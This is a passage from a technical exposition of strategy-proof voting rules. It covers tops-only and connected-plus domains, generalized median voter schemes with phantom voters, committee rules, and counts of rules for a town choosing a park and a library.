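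The earlier semi-single-peaked domain on sizes 1 to 5 with threshold 3 fits it too, again with x = 5 and y = 4, because a voter with peak 1 may rank 5 above 4. In the single-peaked domain, only a voter with peak 5 can do so.

In their taxonomy of one-dimensional domains, Chatterji and Zeng use *critical spots* to describe this extra freedom. A semi-single-peaked domain has a critical spot exactly when it is not single-peaked. Every domain with a critical spot admits a strategy-proof rule that uses more than the peaks, so a tops-only domain cannot have a critical spot.

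The taxonomy covers domains in which swaps of the top two alternatives connect all the alternatives, two rankings are exact opposites, and a further technical condition holds. The usual multi-issue domains don't qualify, because no two alternatives can change places at the top while the rest of the ranking stays the same. Chatterji and Zeng find that if a qualifying domain is tops-only and admits a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule, it is single-peaked when it also admits an anonymous strategy-proof rule and *hybrid* otherwise.

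In a hybrid domain, two thresholds divide a line into a middle part and two outer parts. Preferences are single-peaked on the outer parts, but voters may rank the middle alternatives in any order, except that a voter whose peak lies outside the middle likes the nearer threshold best among them. Chatterji and Zeng illustrate this with a railway whose central stations also have a metro. Residents of the suburbs judge nearby stations by their distance along the railway, but with the metro, all kinds of rankings of the central stations are plausible.

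### Ruling out only small misreports

The proofs so far assume that no misreport is profitable. Panda and colleagues ask what happens if a voter can only report a ranking close to her true one, for example because she has limited information or an institution restricts what she can report. A rule is *locally strategy-proof* if no voter can gain by reporting a ranking adjacent to her true one.

On some domains, local strategy-proofness excludes nothing. No two of the eight rankings in the circular domain are adjacent, so every rule on it, including the Borda count, is locally strategy-proof. However, only dictatorships are both fully strategy-proof and unanimous there.

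On other domains, a unanimous rule that is safe from adjacent lies must be tops-only. Panda and colleagues call a domain *L-tops-only* if every unanimous, locally strategy-proof rule on it is tops-only. The four kinds of one-issue domain listed above are examples, and Chatterji and Zeng's proof shows why if it is adjusted to start with Ben reporting P, Ana's own ranking. The comparison that shows f(P, P) = f(P′, P) then involves only adjacent lies. The rest of the proof follows a chain of swaps that never changes the order of x and y. Each use of the lemma compares adjacent rankings of Ben's, so it too involves only adjacent lies. Panda and colleagues credit Kumar and others (2021) with a general result of this kind, for all domains that meet Sato's condition. On these domains, every unanimous rule that is safe from adjacent lies is safe from all lies.

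Panda and colleagues' own condition allows domains outside this class. Two rankings belong to the same group if they share a peak and swaps can connect them without changing that peak. A domain is *connected with distinct neighbours* if swaps connect all its rankings and if, for each group, the adjacent rankings outside the group have at least two different peaks. The single-peaked domain fails because the only neighbour of 1 2 3 4 is 2 1 3 4. The unrestricted domain passes, and so does the combination of single-peaked and single-dipped rankings on the same line.

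Every minimally rich domain that forces dictatorship on unanimous, locally strategy-proof rules must meet this condition. Suppose a group with peak a borders only on rankings with peak b. Let Ana get her peak unless her ranking is in the group, in which case Ben chooses between a and b. This almost dictatorship is locally strategy-proof, because any adjacent lie that takes Ana out of the group gives her b, which she likes no better than Ben's choice.

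In the other direction, Panda and colleagues prove that, on such a domain, every unanimous rule that is strategy-proof in the full sense is a dictatorship and therefore tops-only. Their result also applies to some domains that do not meet Chatterji and Zeng's conditions. In one example with 21 rankings of five alternatives, nine rankings have the same peak but fall into groups of two and seven, so the Interior Property fails.

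Another example adds the ranking 1 3 2 4 to twelve single-peaked and single-dipped rankings of the alternatives 1 to 4. The Interior Property holds, but the Exterior Property fails for 3 and 2, because no other ranking begins with 1 and 3. The domain also violates Sato's condition, because the only two chains of swaps between 1 3 2 4 and 3 2 1 4 both reverse the order of 2 and 3 and later restore it. Even so, every unanimous, locally strategy-proof rule on these 13 rankings is a dictatorship. Panda and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every minimally rich domain that is connected with distinct neighbours.

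## Conditions that cover multi-issue domains

The Interior Property requires single swaps to connect all admissible rankings with the same peak. Separable preferences often violate it. Suppose Ana wants a small park and a library, and ranks the options (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0). If she comes to prefer size 3 to size 2, separability requires her to reverse these sizes both with and without the library, so her new ranking is (1,1), (3,1), (2,1), (1,0), (3,0), (2,0). If she swapped only (2,1) and (3,1), she would prefer size 3 with the library and size 2 without it, which would violate separability.

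The town has ten separable rankings with peak (1,1). Five place size 2 above size 3, and five do the opposite. Within each group, a series of single swaps can turn any ranking into any other while keeping every ranking along the way separable. No such series connects the two groups, so the theorem of the previous section doesn't apply to the separable domain.

This happens only if some issue has at least three positions, because on a yes/no issue the peak determines the order of the two positions.

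### Where single swaps are enough

The multidimensional single-peaked domain has the Interior Property. For a given peak, the domain contains exactly the rankings that respect a fixed list of comparisons. With peak (1,1), for instance, (2,1) must be above (3,1). If P and P′ are two different rankings that respect the list, at least one pair of neighbours in P is in the opposite order in P′. Swapping that pair in P gives another ranking that respects the list, because P′ respects the list and has the pair in the new order. Repeating such swaps turns P into P′ without leaving the domain.

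Separability allows either size 2 or size 3 to be better and requires only that their ranking be the same with and without the library, so it is not a fixed list of this kind.

In their 2018 paper, Chatterji and Zeng prove that the multidimensional single-peaked domain has the Exterior Property too, so every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on it is tops-only, with or without chance. Their example with two yes/no issues shows how this works. Suppose the town can build a swimming pool, a tennis court, both or neither, and (1,0) means the pool alone. The domain has eight rankings:

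| Peak | One ranking | The other ranking |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
| (1,0) | (1,0), (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) | (1,0), (1,1), (0,0), (0,1) |
| (0,1) | (0,1), (0,0), (1,1), (1,0) | (0,1), (1,1), (0,0), (1,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) | (1,1), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) |

The two rankings in each row differ by one swap in the middle, which gives the Interior Property. For the Exterior Property, take a voter who wants neither facility and one who wants both, and let both prefer the pool alone to the court alone. This chain connects their rankings:

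1. (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1)
2. (1,0), (0,0), (1,1), (0,1)
3. (1,0), (1,1), (0,0), (0,1)
4. (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0)

Rankings 1 and 2 have the same top two alternatives, rankings 2 and 3 have the same peak, and rankings 3 and 4 have the same top two. Each of these shared sets contains (1,0) but not (0,1), so the two alternatives stay isolated throughout. So when Ana wants neither facility, swapping the two single facilities in her ranking does not change the outcome, even if Ben wants both.

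Moving from ranking 1 to ranking 2 swaps two pairs at once, (0,0) with (1,0) and (0,1) with (1,1). The Exterior Property allows this because it does not require pairs to be swapped one at a time. The Interior Property does, and the separable domain fails that requirement.

### Flipping several pairs at once

In their 2019 paper, Chatterji and Zeng add a second kind of step. Two rankings are *adjacent-plus* if both are separable and they differ only in the order of two positions, p and q, on one issue. Then (p, z) and (q, z) switch order for every combination z of positions on the other issues, and no other pair switches. For example, Ana's change of mind about sizes 2 and 3 flips two pairs. A change of mind about the library flips three, one for each park size. In a club with ten candidates, a change of mind about one of them flips 512 pairs.

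With top-separable preferences, a voter cannot change her peak by swapping only one pair of alternatives in her ranking. For example, if her peak moves from (1,0) to (2,0), top-separability requires her to rank (1,1) above (2,1) before the move and below it afterwards, so this pair must flip along with (1,0) and (2,0).

Two properties use both kinds of step:

- The *Interior-plus property* holds if, for any two admissible rankings with the same peak, a chain of admissible rankings with that peak connects them, and each step is a single swap or an adjacent-plus change.
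- The *Exterior-plus property* holds if, for any two admissible rankings that have different peaks and both place a above b, a chain of such steps connects them and every ranking in the chain places a above b.

The Exterior-plus property also includes a *no-detour* condition. If the two peaks differ on only one issue, every peak along the chain must agree with them on all the other issues. For example, a chain from peak (2,0) to peak (3,0) may pass through rankings with peak (1,0), but not through rankings with peak (2,1).

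Chatterji and Zeng call a domain of top-separable preferences *connected-plus* if it has both properties. Their Proposition 2 is the result that matters here:

*On a connected-plus domain, every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is tops-only, whether or not it uses chance.*

The proposition holds without the no-detour condition, which they need for other theorems in the paper. They don't know whether the Exterior-plus property alone is enough.

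### Which domains qualify

The top-separable, separable and multidimensional single-peaked domains are all connected-plus, and so are their intersections and unions.

The 2018 conditions are also sufficient for the top-separable domain. Top-separability amounts to a fixed list of comparisons for each peak, so the argument for single-peaked preferences gives the Interior Property. The Exterior Property follows from the Exterior-plus property, because a single swap or an adjacent-plus change isolates every pair whose order it preserves. The new steps are needed for separable preferences on issues with three or more positions.

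The lexicographically separable domain isn't connected-plus. Suppose Ana's peak is (1,1), she ranks the sizes 1, 2, 3, and the park matters more to her than the library. Her ranking is (1,1), (1,0), (2,1), (2,0), (3,1), (3,0). If the library starts to matter more, it becomes (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0). The separable domain connects these two rankings by three single swaps:

- (2,0) with (3,1),
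- (1,0) with (2,1),
- (1,0) with (3,1).

The two rankings in between are separable but not lexicographic, so the smaller domain lacks them. An adjacent-plus change can't help either, because it never changes which issue matters most.

Yet this domain is tops-only if every issue has at least three positions. Chatterji and Zeng cite an earlier theorem, by Chatterji and other co-authors, that the only unanimous, strategy-proof rules on it choose a dictator for each issue at random, and these rules use only voters' peaks. So the connected-plus condition, like the conditions for one issue, is sufficient but not necessary for a domain to be tops-only.

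A single additional ranking can also break the Exterior-plus property. Suppose a town decides on the size of a park, a library and a pool, and voters have multidimensional single-peaked preferences. Chatterji and Zeng add one voter type who wants the smallest park and neither building. Her ranking obeys single-peakedness except at the bottom, where she places (3,1,1) above (2,1,1). Because her ranking isn't separable, a chain can leave it only by a single swap, and the only swap that leads to another admissible ranking reverses these two alternatives. So no chain from her ranking to that of a voter with peak (3,1,1) keeps (3,1,1) above (2,1,1) throughout.

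### The additional step in the proof

The proof of Proposition 2 follows the one for single swaps until Ana's change flips several pairs at once. Let P and P′ be two of her rankings that are adjacent-plus and have the same peak, and suppose P places size 2 above size 3 while P′ places size 3 above size 2. By the flipped-pair argument, her change from P to P′ either leaves the outcome the same or changes it from a park of size 2 to a park of size 3 with the same library decision. We have to show that the outcome never changes.

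If Ben's peak is the same as Ana's, the earlier argument by induction on the number of voters still shows that her change has no effect. If their peaks differ, the earlier proof moved Ben along a chain that kept one pair isolated. Now several pairs could be affected, so Chatterji and Zeng need another lemma.

*Lemma. Let Ben's rankings Q and Q′ be adjacent-plus and have sizes 2 and 3 in the same order. If Ana's change has no effect when Ben reports Q, it has no effect when he reports Q′.*

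Suppose it did have an effect when he reports Q′ and moved the outcome from (2,1) to (3,1). There are two cases.

1. *Q and Q′ differ about the library.* Ben's switch from Q′ to Q can then change the library decision but not the size of the park. So when he reports Q, the park has size 2 if Ana reports P and size 3 if she reports P′. Her change has an effect there too, which contradicts the assumption.
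2. *Q and Q′ differ about two park sizes.* These can't be 2 and 3, whose order is the same in both rankings, so at least one of sizes 2 and 3 plays no part in Ben's switch. Say he reverses sizes 1 and 2. If Ana reports P′, the outcome is (3,1) for both of his rankings. If she reports P, it is (2,1) when he reports Q′, and his switch to Q can only turn that into (1,1) or leave it alone. Either way, Ana's change again has an effect when he reports Q.

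The argument also works for lotteries. In the first case, Ben's switch can't affect the total probability of a park of size 2, and Ana's change can only take probability away from that size. If the total doesn't fall, she has taken nothing from (2,1) or (2,0).

The argument still has a gap, because the Exterior-plus property guarantees only that Ben's chain keeps one pair in order, say (2,1) above (3,1). Every separable ranking in the chain then also puts (2,0) above (3,0), but the chain may include non-separable rankings that don't. Adjacent-plus changes connect only separable rankings, so the chain must enter and leave non-separable ones by single swaps.

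When a step is a single swap by Ben, the proof exchanges the voters' roles. His peak stays the same, so the earlier argument applies and his swap doesn't change the outcome, whether Ana reports P or P′. Therefore, if her change from P to P′ had no effect before his swap, it has none afterwards. Going through the chain step by step extends this result to every ranking Ben might have.

### A domain with thirty rankings

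Chatterji and Zeng (2023) require a *rich* domain to be minimally rich, to contain two exactly opposite separable rankings, and to have the Interior-plus and Exterior-plus properties.

For any two alternatives a and b, this version of the Exterior-plus property requires a chain along which the order of a and b changes at most once. The chain that satisfies the no-detour condition may be a different one.

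Richness doesn't require top-separability. For example, the unrestricted domain is rich but not connected-plus. To apply Proposition 2 to a rich domain, one must therefore show separately that its rankings are top-separable.

Their example has 30 rankings of the town's six alternatives, all of them top-separable and 27 of them separable. Each alternative is the peak of four or six rankings. These are the six with peak (1,0), a small park and no library:

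| No. | Ranking from best to worst | Swap from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | |
| 2 | (1,0), (3,0), (2,0), (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | (2,0) with (3,0) |
| 3 | (1,0), (3,0), (2,0), (1,1), (3,1), (2,1) | (2,1) with (3,1) |
| 4 | (1,0), (3,0), (1,1), (2,0), (3,1), (2,1) | (2,0) with (1,1) |
| 5 | (1,0), (1,1), (3,0), (2,0), (3,1), (2,1) | (3,0) with (1,1) |
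| 6 | (1,0), (1,1), (3,0), (3,1), (2,0), (2,1) | (2,0) with (3,1) |

This chain shows the Interior-plus property for peak (1,0). Ranking 2 is the only one of the six that isn't separable, because a voter with that ranking prefers size 3 to size 2 without the library but size 2 to size 3 with it. If the domain lacked ranking 2, rankings 1 and 3 would still be adjacent-plus, so the chain would remain valid.

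To change the peak, a voter needs an adjacent-plus step. Reversing sizes 1 and 2 in ranking 1 gives ranking 7, which is (2,0), (1,0), (3,0), (2,1), (1,1), (3,1). Reversing sizes 1 and 3 in ranking 3 gives ranking 11, which is (3,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,1), (1,1), (2,1). The chain 7, 1, 2, 3, 11 leads from peak (2,0) to peak (3,0), and every peak along it lacks the library, as the no-detour condition requires. A voter could also move from ranking 7 to ranking 11 by coming to want the library, changing her ideal size, and then ceasing to want the library. That chain passes through the peaks (2,1) and (3,1), so it is a detour.

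The two routes around the domain also differ in whether they reverse (2,0) and (1,1). Ranking 23 begins (2,1), (3,1), (2,0), (1,1), so it places (2,0) above (1,1), as ranking 1 does. One route from ranking 1 to ranking 23 goes through rankings 2 to 6 and then through rankings with peaks (1,1) and (3,1). It reverses the pair between rankings 3 and 4 and restores the original order only in the last step. The other route goes through ranking 7 and the other rankings with peak (2,0), and it keeps (2,0) above (1,1) throughout.

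The proof must use the second route. Suppose Ana switches between rankings 3 and 4, which differ only in the order of (2,0) and (1,1), and Ben has ranking 23. We start with Ben at ranking 3, where he has Ana's peak, and move him through rankings 2, 1 and 7 to 23. At each step, (2,0) and (1,1) stay isolated, so Ana's swap never changes the outcome. On the other route, Ben's first step would be the same swap, and the lemma would not apply.

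Chatterji and Zeng find that whenever one route between two rankings with different peaks reverses a pair and then restores it, another route between them does not. All 30 rankings are top-separable, so Proposition 2 applies, and every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on the domain is tops-only.

### Chains and option sets compared

On a grid of park sizes and opening days, both methods prove that strategy-proof rules for multidimensional single-peaked preferences use only peaks, but they need different things from the domain. The option-set proof for the grid needs a ranking with y first and z second whenever y and z are neighbouring alternatives. The domain of 30 rankings has no ranking with (2,0) first and (3,0) second, because all four rankings with peak (2,0) place size 1 above size 3. The chain method needs no particular ranking, but it needs enough intermediate ones, so it fails on the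 lexicographic domain, where the rankings are too far apart.

With chains, researchers also don't have to guess the shape of option sets. The option-set method gives no way to guess that shape for the thirty rankings or for the union of two classes. The same chain conditions apply to all these domains, without anyone having to know beforehand which rules are strategy-proof.

Checking the conditions can still be laborious. The list of rankings soon becomes too long to inspect as issues are added, so a result for any number of issues needs a general argument for each class. Chatterji and Zeng, for example, give a direct proof for the multidimensional single-peaked domain.

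With almost no additional work, the chain method also covers rules that use chance. Chatterji and Zeng point out that earlier general conditions for finitely many alternatives applied only to deterministic rules. In the option-set approach, a rule that uses chance gives a voter a choice between lotteries, and her favourite alternative may not determine which lottery she likes best.

If the town is choosing budgets, however, the chain method doesn't work, because amounts of money can vary continuously and a ranking then has no neighbouring pairs to swap. Option sets are used for such problems instead. Weymark's version of the option-set method also allows ties below the top and rules that can't select every alternative, whereas Proposition 2 assumes strict rankings and unanimity over all alternatives.

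Like Weymark's method, Proposition 2 doesn't cover private goods, and Chatterji and Zeng leave issues that involve private goods or payments to future work. They also suggest using connected-plus domains to study local strategy-proofness. For multi-issue decisions, the definition of local strategy-proofness would also have to cover adjacent-plus lies. A separable voter who can swap only one pair of alternatives can't misreport her order of two park sizes and still appear separable.

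In their taxonomy paper, Chatterji and Zeng introduce a less demanding class of multi-issue domains. These domains need only contain a sufficient variety of separable rankings, and their other rankings may violate top-separability, so the class includes the unrestricted domain. Chatterji and Zeng leave a full description of the strategy-proof rules on such domains to later research.

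## Which rules remain on each kind of domain

On a tops-only domain, a unanimous, strategy-proof rule for the town's three voters can be written as a list of 216 outcomes, one for each combination of peaks. If all 720 rankings are admissible, the only such rules are the three dictatorships. There are 54 such rules with separable preferences and 2,322 with multidimensional single-peaked preferences.

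### One issue on a line

Suppose the town decides only the size of the park, from 1 to 10, and voters have single-peaked preferences. Once Ben and Cora have reported, Ana's options form an interval, and she gets the median of its two ends and her own peak. The lower end is the outcome if she reports 1 and the upper end is the outcome if she reports 10, so these two outcomes determine the outcome for any peak she reports. The same is true of Ben and Cora, so the whole rule follows from its outcomes at the 2³ = 8 profiles in which every voter has peak 1 or peak 10.

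For each group S of voters, including the empty group, let a_S be the outcome when the members of S report 1 and everyone else reports 10. If x_A is Ana's peak, the outcome is min{upper end, max{lower end, x_A}}. Replacing each end by the same expression for Ben, and then for Cora, gives the formula that Moulin found in 1980:

outcome = min over all groups S of max{a_S, the peaks of the members of S}.

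The numbers a_S can be any sizes, as long as no group has a higher number than a smaller group it contains. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, call these numbers *fixed ballots* and describe the outcome as the smallest size α for which some group's peaks and fixed ballot are all at or below α.

For two voters, let the fixed ballots be 10 for the empty group, 3 for Ana, 7 for Ben and 1 for both together. The outcome is then

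min{10, max(x_A, 3), max(x_B, 7), max(x_A, x_B, 1)}.

If Ana's peak is 5 and Ben's is 2, the four terms are 10, 5, 7 and 5, so the park has size 5. If Ana's peak is 9 and Ben's is 2, they are 10, 9, 7 and 9, so the park has size 7. Ana always gets her peak if it lies between 3 and 7. Ben can pull the size down to no less than 7 if her peak is above 7, and up to no more than 3 if her peak is below 3.

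The outcome is always either a voter's peak or a fixed ballot. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that a voter whose peak is above the outcome can report 10 instead, and one whose peak is below it can report 1, without changing the outcome. If the outcome is nobody's peak, all voters can move to the ends in this way, so the outcome is the fixed ballot a_S, where S is the group that moved to 1.

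### Phantom voters

If the rule is anonymous, a_S depends only on the number of voters in S, which leaves n + 1 fixed ballots for n voters. The outcome is then the median of the n peaks and these n + 1 ballots, which economists call *phantom voters* because they act like additional voters whose votes never change. Weymark derives this form from the formula with minima and maxima, whereas Moulin proved the two results separately. If the rule is also unanimous, one phantom must be at each end of the line. These two do not affect the median, which leaves the n − 1 phantoms of Moulin's theorem for efficient rules.

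With three voters there are two phantoms. If the peaks are 2, 7 and 9, the outcomes are as follows:

| Phantoms | All five votes in order | Outcome | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 1, 2, **7**, 9, 10 | 7 | selects the median peak |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, **2**, 7, 9 | 2 | selects the smallest peak |
| 10 and 10 | 2, 7, **9**, 10, 10 | 9 | selects the largest peak |
| 4 and 4 | 2, 4, **4**, 7, 9 | 4 | selects 4, or the peak nearest to 4 if all peaks are on one side of it |
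| 4 and 6 | 2, 4, **6**, 7, 9 | 6 | lets one voter limit the size to 6 and two voters limit it to 4 |

According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a strategy-proof rule on the single-peaked domain also prevents groups of voters from gaining by coordinating false reports.

The rules differ in how well they work if some voters do not have single-peaked preferences. Arribillaga and Massó compare them by the set of preferences with which a voter could sometimes gain by lying. One unanimous rule with phantoms is at least as manipulable as another exactly when the interval spanned by its phantoms contains the interval spanned by the other's. In the table, the rule with phantoms at 4 and 4 is therefore less manipulable than the rule with phantoms at 4 and 6, which is less manipulable than the ordinary median. No rule of this kind is more manipulable than the ordinary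 median.

### Yes/no issues

If an issue has only the positions 0 and 1, each fixed ballot is 0 or 1, and the formula lists the groups that can decide the issue. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, describe such rules by their *winning coalitions*. Each issue has its own list of winning coalitions, and the town adopts a proposal if the voters who support it form one. If a group wins, every larger group that contains it must win too, so a voter who supports the library can't help it by voting against it.

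They prove that, with separable preferences over yes/no issues, these are the only strategy-proof rules that can produce every combination of decisions. For three voters and one issue there are 18 such committees:

- One named voter decides (3 committees).
- Two named voters must both agree (3).
- Either of two named voters is enough (3).
- One named voter is enough, and so are the other two together (3).
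- One named voter must agree, and so must at least one of the others (3).
- One vote, two votes or three votes are enough, whoever casts them (3).

Only the last three committees are anonymous. Different issues can have different committees, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 rules for the pool and the court, of which 9 are anonymous. For a three-member club with ten candidates, there are more than three trillion rules. Adding a fourth voter raises the number of committees for a single issue from 18 to 166.

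### Several ordered issues

For issues with more than two positions, Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti introduced the corresponding rules in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993). A *generalized median voter scheme* applies a formula with fixed ballots to each issue, and the ballots may differ between issues. On the multidimensional single-peaked domain, the unanimous, strategy-proof rules are exactly these schemes.

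*Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) describes the same rules with winning coalitions. Each position on an issue has its own list of winning coalitions, and a coalition that wins at one position also wins at every higher one. On each issue, the town starts at the lowest position and moves up until the voters whose peaks are at or below the current position form a winning coalition. A coalition wins at a position if its fixed ballot is no higher than that position.

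Suppose the town builds a park of size 1 if all three voters want that size, and otherwise a park of size 2 if at least one voter wants size 1 or 2. It builds the library if at least one voter wants it. Let the peaks be (3,1) for Ana, (1,0) for Ben and (3,0) for Cora. Only Ben wants size 1, but his vote is enough for size 2, and Ana's vote is enough for the library. The outcome is (2,1), which is nobody's peak.

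Choosing among three park sizes thus requires two committees, one for stopping at size 1 and one for stopping at size 2. Each can be any of the 18, provided that every coalition that wins at size 1 also wins at size 2. Of the 324 pairs, 129 meet this condition, so there are 129 × 18 = 2,322 unanimous, strategy-proof rules for the park and the library. If the rule is anonymous, each committee is defined by the number of votes it requires, which must be at least as high for size 1 as for size 2. This gives 6 rules for the park, one for each way to place two phantoms on three sizes. Combined with the 3 anonymous rules for the library, they give 6 × 3 = 18 anonymous rules for both issues.

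The same rules remain if voters' preferences must be separable as well as single-peaked. Chatterji and Zeng use the following argument. Suppose a voter with peak z gets the alternative x by reporting honestly and would get y by lying. If the rule is strategy-proof on the smaller domain, every separable, single-peaked ranking with peak z places x above y. This requires x to be between z and y on every issue. Every multidimensional single-peaked ranking with peak z then also places x above y, so she doesn't gain by lying on the larger domain either.

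### Why separable preferences leave fewer rules

Separable preferences allow a voter to rank the three park sizes in any of the six possible orders. Every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on this domain splits into one rule for the park and one for the library, as the next section explains. The park rule has to be strategy-proof for all six orders, so it is a dictatorship by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The library still has 18 possible committees, so with three possible dictators for the park there are 3 × 18 = 54 rules. None of them is anonymous, because one voter always decides the park alone. Le Breton and Sen (1999) proved more generally that if every issue has at least three positions, each issue has a dictator, who may differ from issue to issue.

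Four of the six orders are single-peaked. Allowing the other two, 1 3 2 and 3 1 2, eliminates 126 of the 129 park rules, including the median. Suppose Ana's order is 3 1 2, Ben's peak is 1 and Cora's is 2. If Ana is honest, the median is 2, her least preferred size. If she reports 1, the median is 1, which she prefers.

Each additional ranking gives voters new opportunities to lie and so can eliminate rules. For the town, the counts are:

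| Domain | Admissible rankings | Unanimous, strategy-proof rules | Anonymous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rankings | 720 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-separable | 96 | 54 | 0 |
| Separable | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| Multidimensional single-peaked | 52 | 2,322 | 18 |
| Separable and single-peaked | 40 | 2,322 | 18 |

Top-separable preferences leave as many rules as separable ones. The dictator for the park gets her ideal size, and no voter can bring the library closer to her own wishes by voting against them. Going from 52 rankings to the 60 separable ones affects which rules remain far more than going from those 60 to the 96 top-separable ones, because the separable domain drops the common order of park sizes.

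When the alternatives lie on a single line, shrinking the single-peaked domain can allow more strategy-proof rules. Massó and Moreno de Barreda found this for voters who rank sizes only by distance from their ideal size.

Randomization allows few additional rules when preferences are separable. Chatterji and Zeng show that if every issue has at least three positions, only *generalized random dictatorships*, which randomly draw a dictator for each issue, remain on any connected-plus domain that includes the lexicographically separable preferences. This extends an earlier result for lexicographically separable preferences. If the town's three voters choose a park size and the number of days the library opens, there are nine possible pairs of dictators to draw from.

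### The preferences that a given rule allows

We can also start with a rule and ask which preferences make it strategy-proof. Suppose there are four park sizes, two voters and one phantom at size 3. A voter with the ranking 4 3 1 2 can never gain by lying, although her ranking isn't single-peaked. Reporting 4 always gets her size 3 or 4, and she gets 3 only when she can't get 4. A voter with the ranking 4 1 2 3 can gain when the other voter's peak is 1, because an honest report gives size 3 and reporting 1 gives size 1, which she prefers.

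Both rankings place 4 above 3, the only two sizes possible after an honest report. The second ranking fails because it places 3 below sizes that the voter could reach by lying. Barberà, Massó and Neme give an exact condition for schemes in which every voter has some influence at every position. If an alternative b is still possible after a voter's honest report, she must prefer it to every other alternative c in the range for which b lies between her peak and c. The rule with the phantom at 3 allows 12 of the 24 rankings, the 8 single-peaked ones and 4 others.

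Changing the phantom changes the set of preferences allowed. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) uses this to identify single-peaked preferences with two rules on a line, one that selects the smallest peak and one that selects the largest. A minimally rich domain is single-peaked on that line if and only if both rules are strategy-proof on it.

The result also holds for a tree. Each endpoint of the tree defines an *extreme rule*, which selects the position closest to that endpoint among all positions on the paths between voters' peaks. In the town with a centre C and villages N, E and W, suppose the peaks are N, N and E. The rule for W selects C, and the rules for N and E select N and E respectively.

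One direction of the proof needs only a single manipulation. Suppose Ana's peak is t and she prefers a to b, although b lies between t and a. Choose an endpoint such that a lies between b and that endpoint, and let all the other voters have peak b. The rule for this endpoint selects b if Ana reports honestly, but if she reports a, it selects a, which she prefers.

### Which domains allow fair rules

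Bhattacharya and Pramanik assume the line or tree, while Chatterji and colleagues derive it from the existence of a fair rule in the theorem on semi-single-peaked domains described earlier, published in 2013. They call two alternatives *strongly connected* if two admissible rankings are identical except that these alternatives swap first and second place, and they require that a chain of such pairs link any two alternatives.

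The proof needs an even number of voters because it splits them into two equal blocs that each report one ranking, which gives an anonymous rule for two voters. The connections can't form a triangle. If they did, the argument for linked domains would show that a voter who wins one contest within the triangle wins them all, which contradicts anonymity. The proof also rules out longer cycles, so the connections form a tree. Chatterji and colleagues then find the threshold towards which preferences must decline.

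If the rule must always select some voter's peak, the alternatives form a line with the threshold at one end, even if the domain has only ordinary links instead of strong connections. With the threshold at size 1, a voter likes sizes less the further they are below her peak, but may rank sizes above her peak in any order. The rule that selects the smallest peak is strategy-proof when all voters have such preferences.

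This theorem doesn't cover separable domains because no two of their alternatives are strongly connected. In *On strategy-proofness and the salience of single-peakedness*, Chatterji and Massó (2018) cover problems with several issues, infinitely many alternatives and ties below the peak. They also start with two equal blocs, and they call x *above* y if the rule selects x when one bloc has peak x and the other has peak y. In the example with a phantom at 3, size 3 is above 2, which is above 1, and 3 is also above 4. Sizes 2 and 4 can't be compared, and when the blocs have these peaks the rule selects 3, the lowest size above both.

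Chatterji and Massó show that if the domain is rich enough relative to the rule, every anonymous, unanimous, tops-only, strategy-proof rule for two blocs takes a simple form. When the blocs' peaks are x and y, the rule selects x ∨ y, the lowest alternative at or above both in some partial order. A voter with peak x must then like x ∨ y at least as much as z ∨ y, for all y and z, because she gets the first if she is honest and the second if she reports z. They call such preferences *semilattice single-peaked*. Conversely, on any domain of such preferences, the rule that selects the lowest alternative at or above all the voters' peaks has these four properties for every number of voters.

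This result is very general, but the order of the alternatives depends on the rule, and Chatterji and Massó have to assume the tops-only property. For an odd number of voters they need a further condition. Chatterji and Zeng need neither the assumption nor the restriction to an even number, because they require more of the domain. Their 2019 theorem concerns rules without chance:

*On a minimally rich, connected-plus domain, a unanimous, anonymous, strategy-proof rule exists only if the domain is multidimensional single-peaked. Every multidimensional single-peaked domain has such a rule.*

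The positions on each issue may form a line or a branching tree. If the domain also contains two exactly opposite rankings, the positions on every issue must form a line. If one issue's tree branched, some alternative a would lie outside the box between the peaks of those two rankings. The alternative in the box closest to a would lie between a and each peak, so both rankings would place it above a and couldn't be exact opposites.

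For the second half of the theorem, the town can choose a target position on each issue and select the position closest to it on the paths between the voters' peaks. This extends the median rule that places all phantom voters at one position, from a line to trees and from one issue to several.

Chatterji and Zeng also show that most of the hypotheses are necessary. On the top-separable domain,

- a constant rule is anonymous and strategy-proof but not unanimous,
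- a dictator for each issue gives a unanimous, strategy-proof rule that isn't anonymous,
- the rule that selects the most common peak and breaks ties in a fixed order is unanimous and anonymous but not strategy-proof.

Minimal richness also matters, because without it a rule can be strategy-proof even when some preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose nobody's ideal park has size 3, and one voter type ranks (3,1) above (2,1) although her peak is (1,0). Her preferences aren't single-peaked, but a rule with its target at size 1 or 2 never selects size 3, so she can't manipulate the rule. Chatterji and Zeng could not find an example showing that top-separability is necessary on its own.

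They prove a similar theorem for lotteries, with a different notion of fairness. Suppose half the voters rank park sizes 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, the other half rank them 3, 2, 1, and all agree on the library. The *compromise property* requires the rule to give size 2 some probability in such cases. A generalized random dictatorship gives size 2 no probability, because it combines only positions from voters' peaks, which here are sizes 1 and 3. On a minimally rich, connected-plus domain, a unanimous, strategy-proof lottery rule with the compromise property exists only if preferences are multidimensional single-peaked. If they are, drawing the target at random, with a positive probability for every alternative, gives such a rule.

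Both theorems support a conjecture, which Barberà attributes to Faruk Gul, that domains with attractive strategy-proof rules have some form of single-peaked preferences and that these rules are a kind of median.

### Voters who can vote more than once

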